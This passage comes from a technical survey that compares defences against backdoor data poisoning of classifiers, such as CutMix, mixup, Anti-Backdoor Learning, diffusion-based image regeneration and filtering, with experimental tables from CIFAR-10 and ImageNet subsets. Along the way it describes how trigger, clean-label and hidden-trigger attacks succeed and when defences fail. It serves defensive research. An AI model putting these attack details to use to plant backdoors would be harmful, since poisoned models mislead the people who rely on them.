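| mixup, three quarters truck | 75% | 75% |
| mixup, one quarter truck | 25% | 25% |
| CutMix, three quarters truck, patch kept | 100% | 75% |
| CutMix, three quarters truck, patch lost | 0% | 75% |
| CutMix, one quarter truck, patch kept | 100% | 25% |
| CutMix, one quarter truck, patch lost | 0% | 25% |

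A network could learn to set its confidence in "truck" equal to the strength of the trigger. This rule fits every mixup example exactly, without using any feature of a truck. When the attacker shows the network a deer with the patch at full strength, the rule gives "truck" with 100% confidence. The same rule is wrong by 25 or 75 percentage points on every CutMix example. The network can fit those labels only by estimating how much of the picture shows a truck.

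Whether CutMix keeps the patch depends largely on where the box lands. On CIFAR-10, where images measure 32×32 pixels, a 4×4 patch fills 16 of 1,024 pixels, or 1.6%. Suppose the patch occupies rows and columns 23 to 26, and CutMix pastes in a 16×16 box. Of the 289 positions where the box fits inside the image, 189 miss the patch, 49 cover it completely and 51 cover part of it. The label is 75% truck in every case because the box always replaces a quarter of the image.

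CutMix weakens the link between trigger and label but does not remove it, because a larger piece of truck is more likely to include the patch. Consider a very small patch in a random position, and let the truck's share λ take every value between 0 and 1 with equal probability. The patch then survives with probability λ, and the average truck share is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 \lambda^2\,d\lambda}{\int_0^1 \lambda\,d\lambda} = \frac{2}{3} \;\text{ with the patch}, \qquad \frac{\int_0^1 \lambda(1-\lambda)\,d\lambda}{\int_0^1 (1-\lambda)\,d\lambda} = \frac{1}{3} \;\text{ without it}$$

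The patch is still evidence for "truck", but it no longer determines the answer. This argument assumes a small trigger. A pattern spread over the whole picture would lose area in proportion to the drop in the label's weight, much as it loses strength in mixup.

### Patching every image of a class

Borgnia and colleagues tested this situation on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. They put 4×4 random patterns on images of the target class, each in a random position, and left the labels correct. They patched either the whole class (a poison rate of 10%) or a tenth of it (1%). In each run they patched test images from one other class and counted how many the network assigned to the target class. The figures are percentages averaged over 20 runs with different pairs of classes.

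| Training | Clean accuracy, whole class patched | Attack success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy, a tenth patched | Attack success, a tenth patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0 | 98.3 | 94.3 | 45.6 |
| Mixup | 85.3 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 23.9 |
| CutMix | 94.2 | 14.1 | 95.1 | 7.0 |

Under ordinary training, the network loses about as much clean accuracy as it would if it classified nine classes as usual and got every unpatched image of the tenth wrong, which would leave it at 84.9% (nine tenths of 94.3%). CutMix restores the accuracy because many of its mixed images contain, for example, part of a truck and a share of the "truck" label but no patch, so the network has to learn what a truck looks like to fit them.

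Mixup recovers almost no accuracy in the same test, as the derivation predicts. It does better when the attacker patches only a tenth of the class. The other nine tenths are then labeled "truck" but have no trigger, so the rule based on trigger strength no longer fits all the data. Attack success falls by about half.

Filtering works poorly when every example of a class carries the patch, because a perfect filter would delete the whole class and leave no examples to train on. This is the clearest advantage of augmentation, but it applies only against a conspicuous attack.

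In the 2020 version of the study by Borgnia and colleagues, the attack success rate for CutMix with the whole class patched is 36%, compared with 14.1% in the 2021 version. The 2020 results average only four runs, so the 2021 figures are the better estimate. Neither version reports accuracy on triggered inputs, so it is unclear how many patched images the model trained with CutMix classified correctly.

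The stronger methods in the 2020 paper lowered accuracy on clean data, although its title describes protection "without an accuracy tradeoff". In tests against Witches' Brew, an attack that uses no trigger and makes the network misclassify one particular test image, ordinary training reached a clean accuracy of 92.1% and the attack succeeded 90% of the time. Two-way mixup, cutout and CutMix stayed within 0.6 points of that accuracy, but the attack still succeeded 45%, 60% and 75% of the time. Four-way mixup and MaxUp with cutout both cut the success rate to 5%, but they lowered clean accuracy to 87.5% and 86.1%. Borgnia and colleagues attribute the loss from four-way mixup to how drastically it changes the images.

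### A guarantee against a few poisoned samples

All these results are experimental, so a new attack could overturn them. Borgnia and colleagues therefore looked for a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker does to the altered samples. They derived it from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a procedure's output can reveal about any single record.

Let $\mathcal M$ be a procedure that uses randomness to turn one dataset into another, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one example. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set $U$ of possible outputs,

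$$\Pr[\mathcal M(D)\in U] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal M(D')\in U]$$

When ε is small, adding or changing one example hardly affects the probability of any result. This protects the person whose data the example contains. It also limits what a poisoner can do, because a model trained on the output cannot depend much on any one example.

An earlier theorem turns this into a limit on the attack. Let $J$ be the probability that the trained model resists the attack. If the attacker alters at most $l$ examples in $D$ to produce $D'$, then

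$$J(D') \ge e^{-l\epsilon}\,J(D)$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained on the original data would resist the attack with probability 98%. An attacker who poisons five samples cannot push this below 59%. With 50 poisoned samples, the guaranteed minimum falls below 1%, which is too low to be useful. The guarantee therefore helps only against a few poisoned samples, but poisoning even 1% of CIFAR-10 means poisoning 500.

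DP-InstaHide is a procedure that meets the definition. It draws $k$ images at random, averages them, adds random noise of scale σ to the result, and repeats this $T$ times to build a new training set. (An earlier method called InstaHide multiplied the averaged images by random masks instead of adding noise, and researchers soon broke it.) One image makes up only $1/k$ of each average, so changing that image moves the average by only $1/k$ as much, and the same noise hides the change better. Borgnia and colleagues prove that

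$$\epsilon \le \frac{T}{k\sigma}$$

For noise alone, $k$ is 1 and the limit is $T/\sigma$. Mixing $k$ images divides the limit by $k$, so the guarantee is described as at least $k$ times stronger. Mixing also improves ordinary accuracy, which noise does not, so it adds protection with less harm to accuracy than adding more noise would.

The practical force of the guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. The theorem also contains a tighter expression, for an original dataset of $n$ images:

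$$\epsilon = T\log\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}+\frac{k}{n}\,e^{1/(k\sigma)}\right)$$

With $n = T = 50{,}000$, as for CIFAR-10, and σ = 1, going from one image to four lowers ε by about a third, from 1.72 to 1.14. The gain is larger with less noise, but ε is then so large that the guarantee is meaningless.

The scale of the images is a more serious difficulty. The theorem assumes that the pixel differences between any two images add up to at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can differ by as much as 3,072, because each has 32×32 pixels in three colours. Setting σ = 1 in the theorem would therefore mean adding noise 3,072 times larger than the full range of a pixel. Borgnia and colleagues used noise of at most 32/255 of that range. The theorem supports the idea that mixing and noise reinforce each other, but it cannot explain the protection measured in their experiments.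 They say that the defence works better in practice than the theory guarantees, and suggest that this is because the theory covers the worst case.

### DeepSweep

*DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses augmentation after the network has learned the backdoor. An owner who has only a suspect dataset first trains a network on it in the ordinary way. The method can also help a customer who received a backdoored model without its training data.

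Qiu and colleagues began with a library of 71 image transformations, including geometric distortions, compression, blurring, noise and colour changes. They tried each one on three backdoored models, discarded any that reduced clean accuracy below 70% on at least one model, and ranked the rest by how well they suppressed the attack. The best single transformation, a random combination of shifting, rotating and scaling, left an average attack success rate of 58.3%, down from 98.8% for unaltered images, so they combined the top six. The other five were a random shrinking of the image with padding around it, a distortion like that of a camera lens, and three versions of a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours.

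The defence has two steps. The owner first fine-tunes the backdoored network (trains it a little further) for five passes over 10,000 clean images altered by all six transformations. This weakens the network's response to the trigger and trains it to handle distorted images. Once the network is in use, every incoming image goes through three of the transformations before it is classified, which damages the trigger. Two of these are median filters, and the third randomly shifts, rotates and scales the image.

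Neither fine-tuning the model nor transforming its inputs was enough alone. On PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs, applying all six transformations to incoming images without fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy from 96% to 40%, and a watermark trigger still succeeded 36% of the time. Fine-tuning alone removed the watermark backdoor completely, but a square trigger on the same dataset still worked every time. With both steps, the average success rate over eight attacks fell from 95.4% to 5.3%. The highest remaining rate was 18%, for a nearly invisible trigger on CIFAR-10.

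DeepSweep also lowered average clean accuracy from 90.7% to 83.1%. The figure for each attack comes from only 200 images, so one image changes it by half a point, but an average loss of 7.6 points is too large to be sampling error. It is also much larger than the loss from CutMix. DeepSweep needs 10,000 trusted images as well, five times as many as Confusion Training had in its main tests. It therefore lacks two advantages of augmentation, which usually loses little accuracy and needs no trusted data.

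### Replacing the images with generated ones

The most drastic form of variation is to replace every training image with a newly generated one. Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, do this with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by gradually removing noise. The model uses each original image as a guide to produce a new picture with similar content, which won't necessarily include a small trigger from the corner of the original.

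In a dirty-label attack, this removes the trigger but leaves the wrong label. If the attacker added a trigger to a picture of a dog and labelled it "cat", the new picture shows a dog without a trigger, still labelled "cat". Struppek and colleagues address the wrong label with distillation, in which one network is trained on the predictions of another. They first train a teacher network on the original suspect data, so it may well contain the backdoor. They then train a student network only on the generated pictures, with a loss that gives equal weight to the dataset's label and the teacher's prediction. Because the generated picture of the dog has no trigger, the teacher's backdoor stays inactive and the teacher predicts "dog".

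They tested the method on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with a poison rate of about 10%. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The ordinary augmentation column is for a student trained with the same kind of teacher on the original images, with their colour, position, angle and size randomly changed.

| Trigger | No defence | Ordinary augmentation with teacher | Generated images alone | Generated images with teacher |
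|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 99.9 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 1.1 |
| White patch | 92.0 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Black patch | 95.7 | 63.7 | 23.7 | 1.5 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 96.9 | 94.4 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| Faint Hello Kitty picture over the whole image | 85.4 | 68.0 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

Training on generated images with a teacher lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Without the teacher, accuracy fell much further, from 82.8% to 74.6% even on unpoisoned data, because the generated images do not always show the right object. Ordinary augmentation kept clean accuracy at or above the undefended level but hardly affected the noise trigger. Struppek and colleagues point out that its success against two of the patches may overstate its effectiveness, because random shifts and rotations disrupt a trigger that always sits in the same corner.

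The method fails against some triggers. Blue patches succeeded 97.5% of the time even with the full defence, because the diffusion model tends to copy such striking colours into the pictures it generates. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with a poison rate of about 1%, the Hello Kitty trigger succeeded 84.3% of the time with the defence and 80.0% without it. Struppek and colleagues observed pink areas and flowers in many of the generated pictures and suggest that these became new triggers. The teacher probably contributed, since the attack succeeded only 1.9% of the time against a student trained on generated pictures without a teacher. If the teacher responds to the pink areas, it will pass the target label on to the student. For the other triggers on this dataset, the full defence reduced attack success to between 0.4% and 4.0% and lowered clean accuracy by about three points.

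Generating one picture takes just under a second, so generating 50,000 one after another would take up to 14 hours.

An owner can reduce the loss of accuracy by replacing only the images that look suspicious. *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly adds noise to each training image and removes it with a diffusion model. It keeps 50 intermediate pictures and classifies them with a network trained on the suspect data. The network should label a clean picture of an airplane "airplane" every time, but it should switch from "airplane" to "bird" on a poisoned picture of a bird once the noise has destroyed the trigger. The method uses these changes to find the suspect images and the target class, then replaces the suspect images in that class with cleaned versions and corrects their labels.

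This again requires judging examples, so DataElixir is partly a filter, but it keeps an altered version of any clean image it wrongly suspects. At a 10% poison rate on CIFAR-10, it averaged 93.35% clean accuracy and a 1.51% attack success rate over eight attacks. Clean accuracy was 0.26 points higher than with no defence. But the diffusion model has to come from a safe source. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on data containing the same patch trigger, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. A diffusion model trained on celebrity faces still stopped the five attacks they tried, but clean accuracy was only 89% to 91%.

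A diffusion model can also provide a formal guarantee against small changes to the pixels of training images. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) uses an off-the-shelf model to clean the images. This reduced the success rates of seven clean-label attacks to between 0% and 16%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Those attacks aim to make the network misclassify a particular test input, so the result is only indirect evidence of how well the defense works against backdoor triggers.

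Later work has tried to make regeneration faster and less damaging. *PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) compresses each image into an 8×8 grid of codes, each chosen from a fixed list of 512, and rebuilds the image from them. The list is long enough to cover common visual features but too short to record a faint trigger as well. The owner can train the compression network on the suspect data and needs no outside model.

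Branch and colleagues tested the new method against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Attack success fell from 44.0% to 1.6%, while clean accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 94.9% without a defence. A defence based on a diffusion model achieved the same attack success rate but reduced clean accuracy to 91.0% and took more than 50 times as long. JPEG compression was almost as effective against the trigger as either method, with an attack success rate of 1.8% and a clean accuracy of 92.9%. The new method's advantage is therefore mainly in accuracy. Narcissus was the only attack with a trigger that Branch and colleagues clearly tested. The paper also credits some of the competing defences to unrelated publications, which is a reason to wait for an independent test.

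Researchers have also begun to study attacks on generated training data. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) found that existing clean-label attacks lose much of their effect when applied directly to generated images, and it studies attacks designed for such images.

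## The case for keeping suspected points but using them differently

A filter must decide whether to keep or remove each example, often on weak evidence, and a few mistakes can leave the backdoor in place. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) report in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that several powerful attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. If an attacker poisons 10% of that dataset, or 5,000 images, a filter that catches 98% of them leaves 100 behind. Augmentation avoids this decision, but ordinary shifts, rotations and colour changes hardly affected the noise trigger that Struppek and colleagues tested.

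Because detection is unreliable, a third approach keeps the suspected images in the training set but uses them differently from the rest. The defender may drop or replace an image's label, or use the image as an example of what the network should not do.

### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks, each with a poison rate of 10%. In every case, the average training loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones, because a trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than what a bird looks like. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes through the data.

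Simply deleting the examples with the lowest loss does not work well. The average hides some poisoned samples whose loss stays high, and after about 20 passes many clean images have a low loss too. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore begins by widening the gap. For an example with loss $\ell$, the network minimises

$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\,\ell$$

with γ set to 0.5. Above 0.5, training reduces the loss as usual. Below 0.5 the sign flips and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the example's label a probability of about 61%, so clean images hover around that level of confidence. The loss on poisoned samples falls so quickly that many of them escape below the threshold anyway.

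After 20 of the 100 passes, the defender isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 passes, training minimises the average loss on the other 99% minus the average loss on the isolated examples. The network learns the ordinary images while learning to misclassify the isolated ones, which means not giving the target label when the trigger is present. At a poison rate of 10%, the defender isolates at most 500 of the 5,000 poisoned samples, and the other 4,500 or more continue to reinforce the backdoor. The method can still work because all the poisoned samples share the same link between trigger and target class, and the isolated images are enough to break it.

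With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, ABL reduced the attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7% on average over ten attacks and raised clean accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8%. The results varied widely between attacks. With ABL, two clean-label attacks succeeded less than 0.1% of the time and BadNet 3.0%, but Blend succeeded 16.2% of the time, and an attack that combines features of several classes succeeded 29.8% of the time. When the training data was not poisoned, ABL lowered clean accuracy from 89.1% to 88.4%.

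Li and colleagues also tested deleting the isolated images and retraining from scratch. They isolated 20% of the data because most of the alternatives to ABL fail with 1%. After deletion, the BadNet attack succeeded 11.2% of the time, compared with 3.0% for ABL, and clean accuracy was about 86% in both cases. The ABL figures match those in the main results, so they probably come from isolating 1%. If so, training against 500 images did more to remove the backdoor than deleting 10,000.

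*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) applies the idea to models that summarise text, raising the loss on detected poison for at most 50 small steps. Every ten steps, the defender checks the model's summaries of 500 clean examples and restores the previous version of the model if their quality has dropped below 95% of the original score.

### Decoupled training

ABL lets the network learn the backdoor and then tries to remove it, whereas Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, try to prevent the network from learning it. They argue that poisoned samples form a separate cluster because ordinary training uses the labels to shape the whole network from the start.

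The method first trains most of the network without labels. It uses SimCLR, a form of self-supervised learning, which makes randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to give copies of the same image similar representations. The heavy alterations damage the trigger, and without labels the network can't learn to connect it to the target class. The network therefore represents a poisoned picture of a dog labelled "cat" similarly to other pictures of dogs.

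The defender then freezes this part of the network and trains only the final layers, using all the labels. The poisoned dog lies among dogs, so the label "cat" produces a large loss. The defender treats the half of the dataset with the smallest loss as credible. Finally, the defender unfreezes the network and trains all of it on the credible half with labels and the other half without them. The training method, MixMatch, predicts labels for the unlabeled images, so the network still learns from the content of clean images that the defender wrongly doubted.

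Huang and colleagues tested each stage on CIFAR-10 with four attacks: BadNet, Blend and WaNet at a poison rate of 5%, and a clean-label attack at 2.5% (a quarter of the target class). The table gives the range across the four attacks, in per cent.

| Version | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1–94.9 | 98.3–100 |
| Ordinary training in place of the self-supervised stage | 81.9–93.7 | 98.4–100 |
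| Self-supervised stage, then final layers trained on all labels | 81.2–82.3 | 5.1–7.1 |
| The same, then final layers tuned on the credible half only | 77.4–78.9 | 1.4–5.9 |
| Full method | 91.2–92.4 | 0.3–1.7 |

The self-supervised stage provides most of the protection. It lowers attack success to 7% or less before the defender has judged any example. If the defender skips this stage but still drops half of the labels, the attack succeeds almost every time.

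Ignoring the doubtful half reduces attack success further but lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 to 4.4 points. The full method gains about 13 points over that version, but it also unfreezes the rest of the network, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from keeping the images. The paper reports a loss of less than two points of clean accuracy under dirty-label attacks, but its CIFAR-10 results show losses of 2.0 to 3.1 points. On a subset of ImageNet, the method lost at most half a point and kept attack success at or below 0.33%.

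Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, tested relabelling without first identifying suspected points. They trained a network on a labelled fifth of CIFAR-10, used it to predict new labels for all the images, and trained again on those predictions. Before predicting the labels, they cropped the labelled images to half their size and flipped them upside down to hide the trigger. With 10% of the images poisoned, attacks using a grey patch succeeded 75.0% of the time and those using a coloured patch 50.9%, while clean accuracy fell from about 81.5% to 70.4%. When they grouped the images with SimCLR and took the initial labels from those groups, the grey-patch attack succeeded only 0.9% of the time, but clean accuracy was just 72.0%. The SimCLR result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' finding that self-supervised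 representations weaken the backdoor.

### The Victim and the Beneficiary

*The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses two networks. The "Victim" learns the backdoor so that it can identify poisoned data, and the "Beneficiary" is the network the owner will use.

The Victim trains on the whole dataset for one pass. The defender then measures how uncertain it is about each image by the entropy of its predicted probabilities $p_k$:

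$$e = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

With ten classes, entropy is 2.30 if the network gives every class the same probability, and about 0.08 if it gives one class 99% and divides the rest equally. Early in training, the Victim's predictions have low entropy for images with the trigger and higher entropy for most others. The defender rescales the entropies to run from 0 to 1 and marks images below a threshold as suspicious. From then on, the Victim trains only on the suspicious images, so it gets better at recognising triggers and stays poor at recognising ordinary objects.

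The Beneficiary trains on the remaining, credible images. Some poisoned samples will be among them, so Zhu and colleagues add an augmentation called AttentionMix. It uses the network's own activations to find the part of an image that most influences it. Let $M$ be 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere. The method leaves the rest of image $x_1$ alone and blends the region with the same area of another image $x_2$:

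$$\tilde x = (1-M)\odot x_1 + \lambda_2\,M\odot x_1 + \lambda_3\,M\odot x_2$$

To set the weights, let $w_1$ be the share of the first image's activation that falls inside the region and $w_2$ the share of the second image's activation in the same area. Then $\lambda_2 = w_1/(w_1+w_2)$ and $\lambda_3 = w_2/(w_1+w_2)$. (The published formula for $w_1$ leaves the activations out of the numerator, which could make the share larger than 1 and must be a misprint.) The new label is

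$$\tilde y = (1-w_1)\,y_1 + w_1(\lambda_2 y_1 + \lambda_3 y_2)$$

In the paper's example, 87% of a cat picture's activation lies in the region. The method fills the region with a blend of roughly 55% cat and 45% dog and changes the label to 61% cat and 39% dog.

If a network relies on a trigger, AttentionMix's region should cover it, whereas CutMix chooses its box at random and often misses. But when nearly all the activation falls on the trigger, the formulas reduce to mixup within that region, and the trigger's strength again matches its share of the label. AttentionMix therefore has the same theoretical weakness as mixup, so the argument for it has to come from experiments.

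In the final stage, the defender removes the labels of the suspicious images and uses the Beneficiary to predict new ones. If the Beneficiary has learned part of the backdoor, it may predict the target class for a poisoned image. The defender therefore subtracts the Victim's prediction from the Beneficiary's. If the Victim gives the target class a probability of 70%, the weight of that label falls from 1 to 0.3. The correct label of a clean image loses little weight, because the Victim usually misclassifies clean images. The defender also applies this suppression to the credible images.

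Zhu and colleagues added these parts one at a time on CIFAR-10, at a stated poison rate of 10%. If that meant 10% of the whole training set, the clean-label attack would have to poison every image in the target class. This is unlikely because the undefended network's clean accuracy was 95%, so the figure is probably a share of the class. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. The Dynamic attack uses a different trigger for each image.

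| Version | BadNet | Blend | WaNet | Dynamic | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 99.8 | 95.8 | 95.2 | 96.9 |
| Filtering only | 10.0 | 76.7 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 2.7 |
| Adding AttentionMix | 0.4 | 1.4 | 25.2 | 50.0 | 2.1 |
| Adding guessed labels for suspects | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 28.8 | 3.3 |
| Adding suppression for suspects | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Full method | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

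These results are the best evidence for combining the two remedies. Filtering alone barely affected the WaNet and Dynamic attacks, but AttentionMix had a large effect on both. AttentionMix lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and bringing back the suspicious images raised it by more than that. The full method reached 93.9% to 94.4% clean accuracy, within 0.8 points of the accuracy without a defence in all five cases.

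However, no version uses AttentionMix without the filter, so the experiment cannot show how much the filter adds. The evidence that AttentionMix is better than older augmentations is also weak. When Zhu and colleagues replaced only AttentionMix with CutMix, attack success was 0.4% for BadNet, 1.1% for Blend and 1.2% for the clean-label attack, about the same as with AttentionMix. They report a large advantage for AttentionMix on WaNet and Dynamic, but the published figures for the two attacks are identical to the last digit, both for mixup and for CutMix. This looks like a copying error in at least one column.

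Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, also argue that a rough separation is enough if later training can deal with the poison that remains. They make tiny changes to each image, calculated to alter the network's prediction, and delete the images whose prediction stays the same. This catches conspicuous patches, because the network keeps predicting the target class despite the changes, but it misses subtle triggers such as Blend and WaNet. They then train a new network on images with larger changes of the same kind, which suppresses the subtle triggers but would not have stopped the patches.

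### Non-adversarial backdoors

In *Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game*, Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue (2023) plant a second backdoor that works for the defender. They guess the true label of each image in the 5% of the data that looks most suspicious. If the guess differs from the given label, they replace the label with the guess and put a black 2×2 square in the corner of the image. They leave all other images unchanged.

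The defender then trains a network as usual. The network learns to associate the trigger alone with the target class, but the trigger and stamp together with a different class. Once the network is in use, the defender stamps every incoming image. The stamp has little effect on clean images because it appeared mostly alongside the trigger during training.

On CIFAR-10, at a poison rate of 10% (2.5% for a clean-label attack), this reduced average attack success over five attacks from 99.5% to 0.5% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success fell from 99.6% to 0.9% and clean accuracy from 64.4% to 62.8%. The label guesses came from a network trained on a trusted 5% of the data, but a self-supervised network can supply them without trusted images.

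The defence depends on detecting enough of the poison. Liu and colleagues used SPECTRE to find suspected points and varied how many they selected. When the Dynamic attack poisoned 10% of the data, treating 1% as suspect left attack success at 53.7%, while treating 5% as suspect reduced it to 0.5%. Treating too many points as suspect can also reduce clean accuracy, which fell from 94.7% to 90.7% when 1% of the data was poisoned and 10% was treated as suspect.

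Despite the low attack success rate, accuracy on triggered inputs averaged only 73.0% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.9% for ABL, because the network reproduces the defender's guesses, many of which are wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest classifying each input with and without the stamp and rejecting it if the two answers differ. With this check, the network rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of triggered images, but it also rejected 3.4% of clean ones.

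### How much ordinary augmentation contributes

Much of a defence's success can come from augmentation that its designers treat as a routine setting. Yue, Xia and colleagues (2022) report an example in *Model-Contrastive Learning for Backdoor Defense*. They tested two methods for removing a backdoor from a trained network, giving each a trusted 5% of the training data. Fine-tuning continues training the network on those images. Neural attention distillation (NAD) fine-tunes a copy of the network, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activations.

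NAD and fine-tuning both depended heavily on random crops and horizontal flips. On CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%, a small patch trigger succeeded 91.08% of the time after NAD without crops and flips, and 5.14% of the time with them. For a clean-label attack that lays a faint wave pattern over the image, adding crops and flips lowered the success rate from 84.3% to 6.8% after NAD, and from 96.7% to 68.2% after fine-tuning.

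The trusted images contain no trigger, so the crops and flips cannot help by damaging it. They more likely help because the network already classifies those images correctly and has little to learn from them unless they change. When only the defended network is trained with augmentation, the benefit of augmentation can be mistaken for that of another part of the defence. Li and colleagues trained their undefended networks without augmentation but used crops, flips and cutout with ABL and the competing defences, so some of ABL's measured benefit may come from augmentation. Zhu and colleagues used crops and flips even without a defence, so their comparison is more informative.

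### One training procedure and more settings

ABL, decoupled training and the two-network method each produce one trained network rather than a cleaned dataset, so the owner has to repeat the procedure to train another network. The owner also has to choose more settings. ABL needs a loss threshold, a time to switch stages and a share of the data to isolate. Zhu and colleagues used three warm-up passes and a final entropy threshold of 0.2 on CIFAR-10, but six passes and 0.4 on a subset of ImageNet.

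The designers reply that the settings need little adjustment. Li and colleagues used the same three values in all their main experiments. Huang and colleagues describe the share of data treated as credible as their only key setting, and they always kept it at half. Filters have settings too, such as the expected number of poisoned images.

Results from other laboratories make the first part of this reply less convincing. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned by the Dynamic attack, Li and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 18.5% after ABL. Zhu and colleagues measured 94.2%, and Liu and colleagues, who added a round of fine-tuning, measured 1.7%. Results for decoupled training varied just as much on a clean-label attack, from 0.01% in Huang and colleagues' test to 91.1% in Zhu and colleagues'. Differences in the networks and the poison probably explain part of this variation, but an owner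 cannot assume that the published settings will work on a new dataset.

Non-adversarial backdoors address the objection about the training procedure more directly, because the defender changes only the data and can then train different networks on it in the usual way. Liu and colleagues used the same method with ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, and average attack success was even lower on ResNet-50, at 0.2%. But everyone who uses such a network has to stamp its inputs, because the attacker's backdoor is still there and an image with the trigger but no stamp can activate it.

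## Experiments that compare the two on the same attack

Most researchers compare a filter with other filters, or an augmentation with ordinary training, so their results do not show whether an owner should filter or augment. In 2021, Borgnia and colleagues tested both on the same poisoned data, and augmentation did much better.

### CutMix and mixup against two filters

Borgnia and colleagues used the milder version of their CIFAR-10 patch test, in which the attacker patches 500 images, a tenth of one class, and leaves the labels correct. They trained ResNet-18 with ordinary training, with mixup, with CutMix, and on data cleaned by one of two filters. The figures are percentages averaged over 20 runs.

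| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 45.6 |
| CutMix | 95.1 | 7.0 |
| Mixup | 94.4 | 23.9 |
| Spectral Signatures | 92.3 | 48.3 |
| Activation Clustering | 89.4 | 44.0 |

CutMix prevented about 85% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and slightly raised clean accuracy. The filters lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 and 4.9 points and gave almost no protection. The small rise in attack success under Spectral Signatures is probably noise, because success depends heavily on which two classes the attacker picks.

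A filter that does no better than chance would produce much the same result. If Borgnia and colleagues used the usual removal rule, Spectral Signatures deleted 750 images from each class of 5,000. Deleting 750 at random from the target class would remove about 75 of the 500 poisoned images and leave the poisoned share of the class at 10%. If the filter removed none of the poisoned images, that share would rise to 11.8%. Either way, the owner loses 15% of the training set.

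CutMix did not remove the backdoor entirely. The network still classified 7.0% of patched images as the target class. Its clean accuracy was 94.3%, so it misclassified 5.7% of ordinary images, an average of about 0.6% for each of the nine wrong classes. The 7.0% rate is well above that average, although the patch itself may cause a few extra errors.

### Two harder backdoors

Borgnia and colleagues repeated the comparison with two attacks that are harder to detect. In the clean-label backdoor, the attacker distorts images of the target class before adding the patch, so that the network relies less on the object in the image. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, no training image contains the patch. The attacker makes small changes to target-class images so that the network represents them much like patched images of another class. The attacker then uses the patch only once the system is running.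 The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-trigger | 60 | 65 | 55 | 20 | 10 |
| Clean-label | 65 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 15 |

The ranking is the same as in the patch test, but the evidence is weaker. Each figure comes from 20 trials and is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that each trial was scored as a success or a failure. If so, 60% and 65% differ by one trial. CutMix clearly did better than no defence. The clean-label attack succeeded three times against CutMix and nine times against Activation Clustering, but two equally good defences would differ by at least that much about one time in twelve. Borgnia and colleagues give no clean accuracy for these runs.

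The hidden-trigger result also shows that CutMix can work against an attack whose training images contain no patch to cut up. The attacker calculates the changes for the whole image, so replacing part of it presumably disrupts them.

Both attacks may be much weaker in other settings. *Sleeper Agent* (2021), which introduces a newer hidden-trigger attack, tested both on ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Without any defence, the hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded 3.5% of the time and the clean-label backdoor 2.8%. That test limited how visible the alterations could be, which may explain part of the gap. Borgnia and colleagues may also have used a setting that favours the attacker, such as retraining only the last layers of an existing network.

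Activation Clustering did better than CutMix against Witches' Brew, the attack without a trigger. It reduced the attack's success rate to 30%, and only four-way mixup and MaxUp with cutout reduced it further. CutMix again did better against two older attacks without triggers. The success rate was 5% with CutMix and 45% with Activation Clustering for one attack, and 50% and 75% for the other.

### Why the two filters failed

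The poisoned images in all three backdoor attacks have correct labels. Tran and colleagues' argument for filtering depends on the trigger dominating the network's decision, but a trigger has less influence when it appears on correctly labelled images. In the patch test, the undefended network assigned fewer than half of the patched test images to the target class. It had learned the trigger only weakly, so its representations of patched and unpatched trucks were probably similar.

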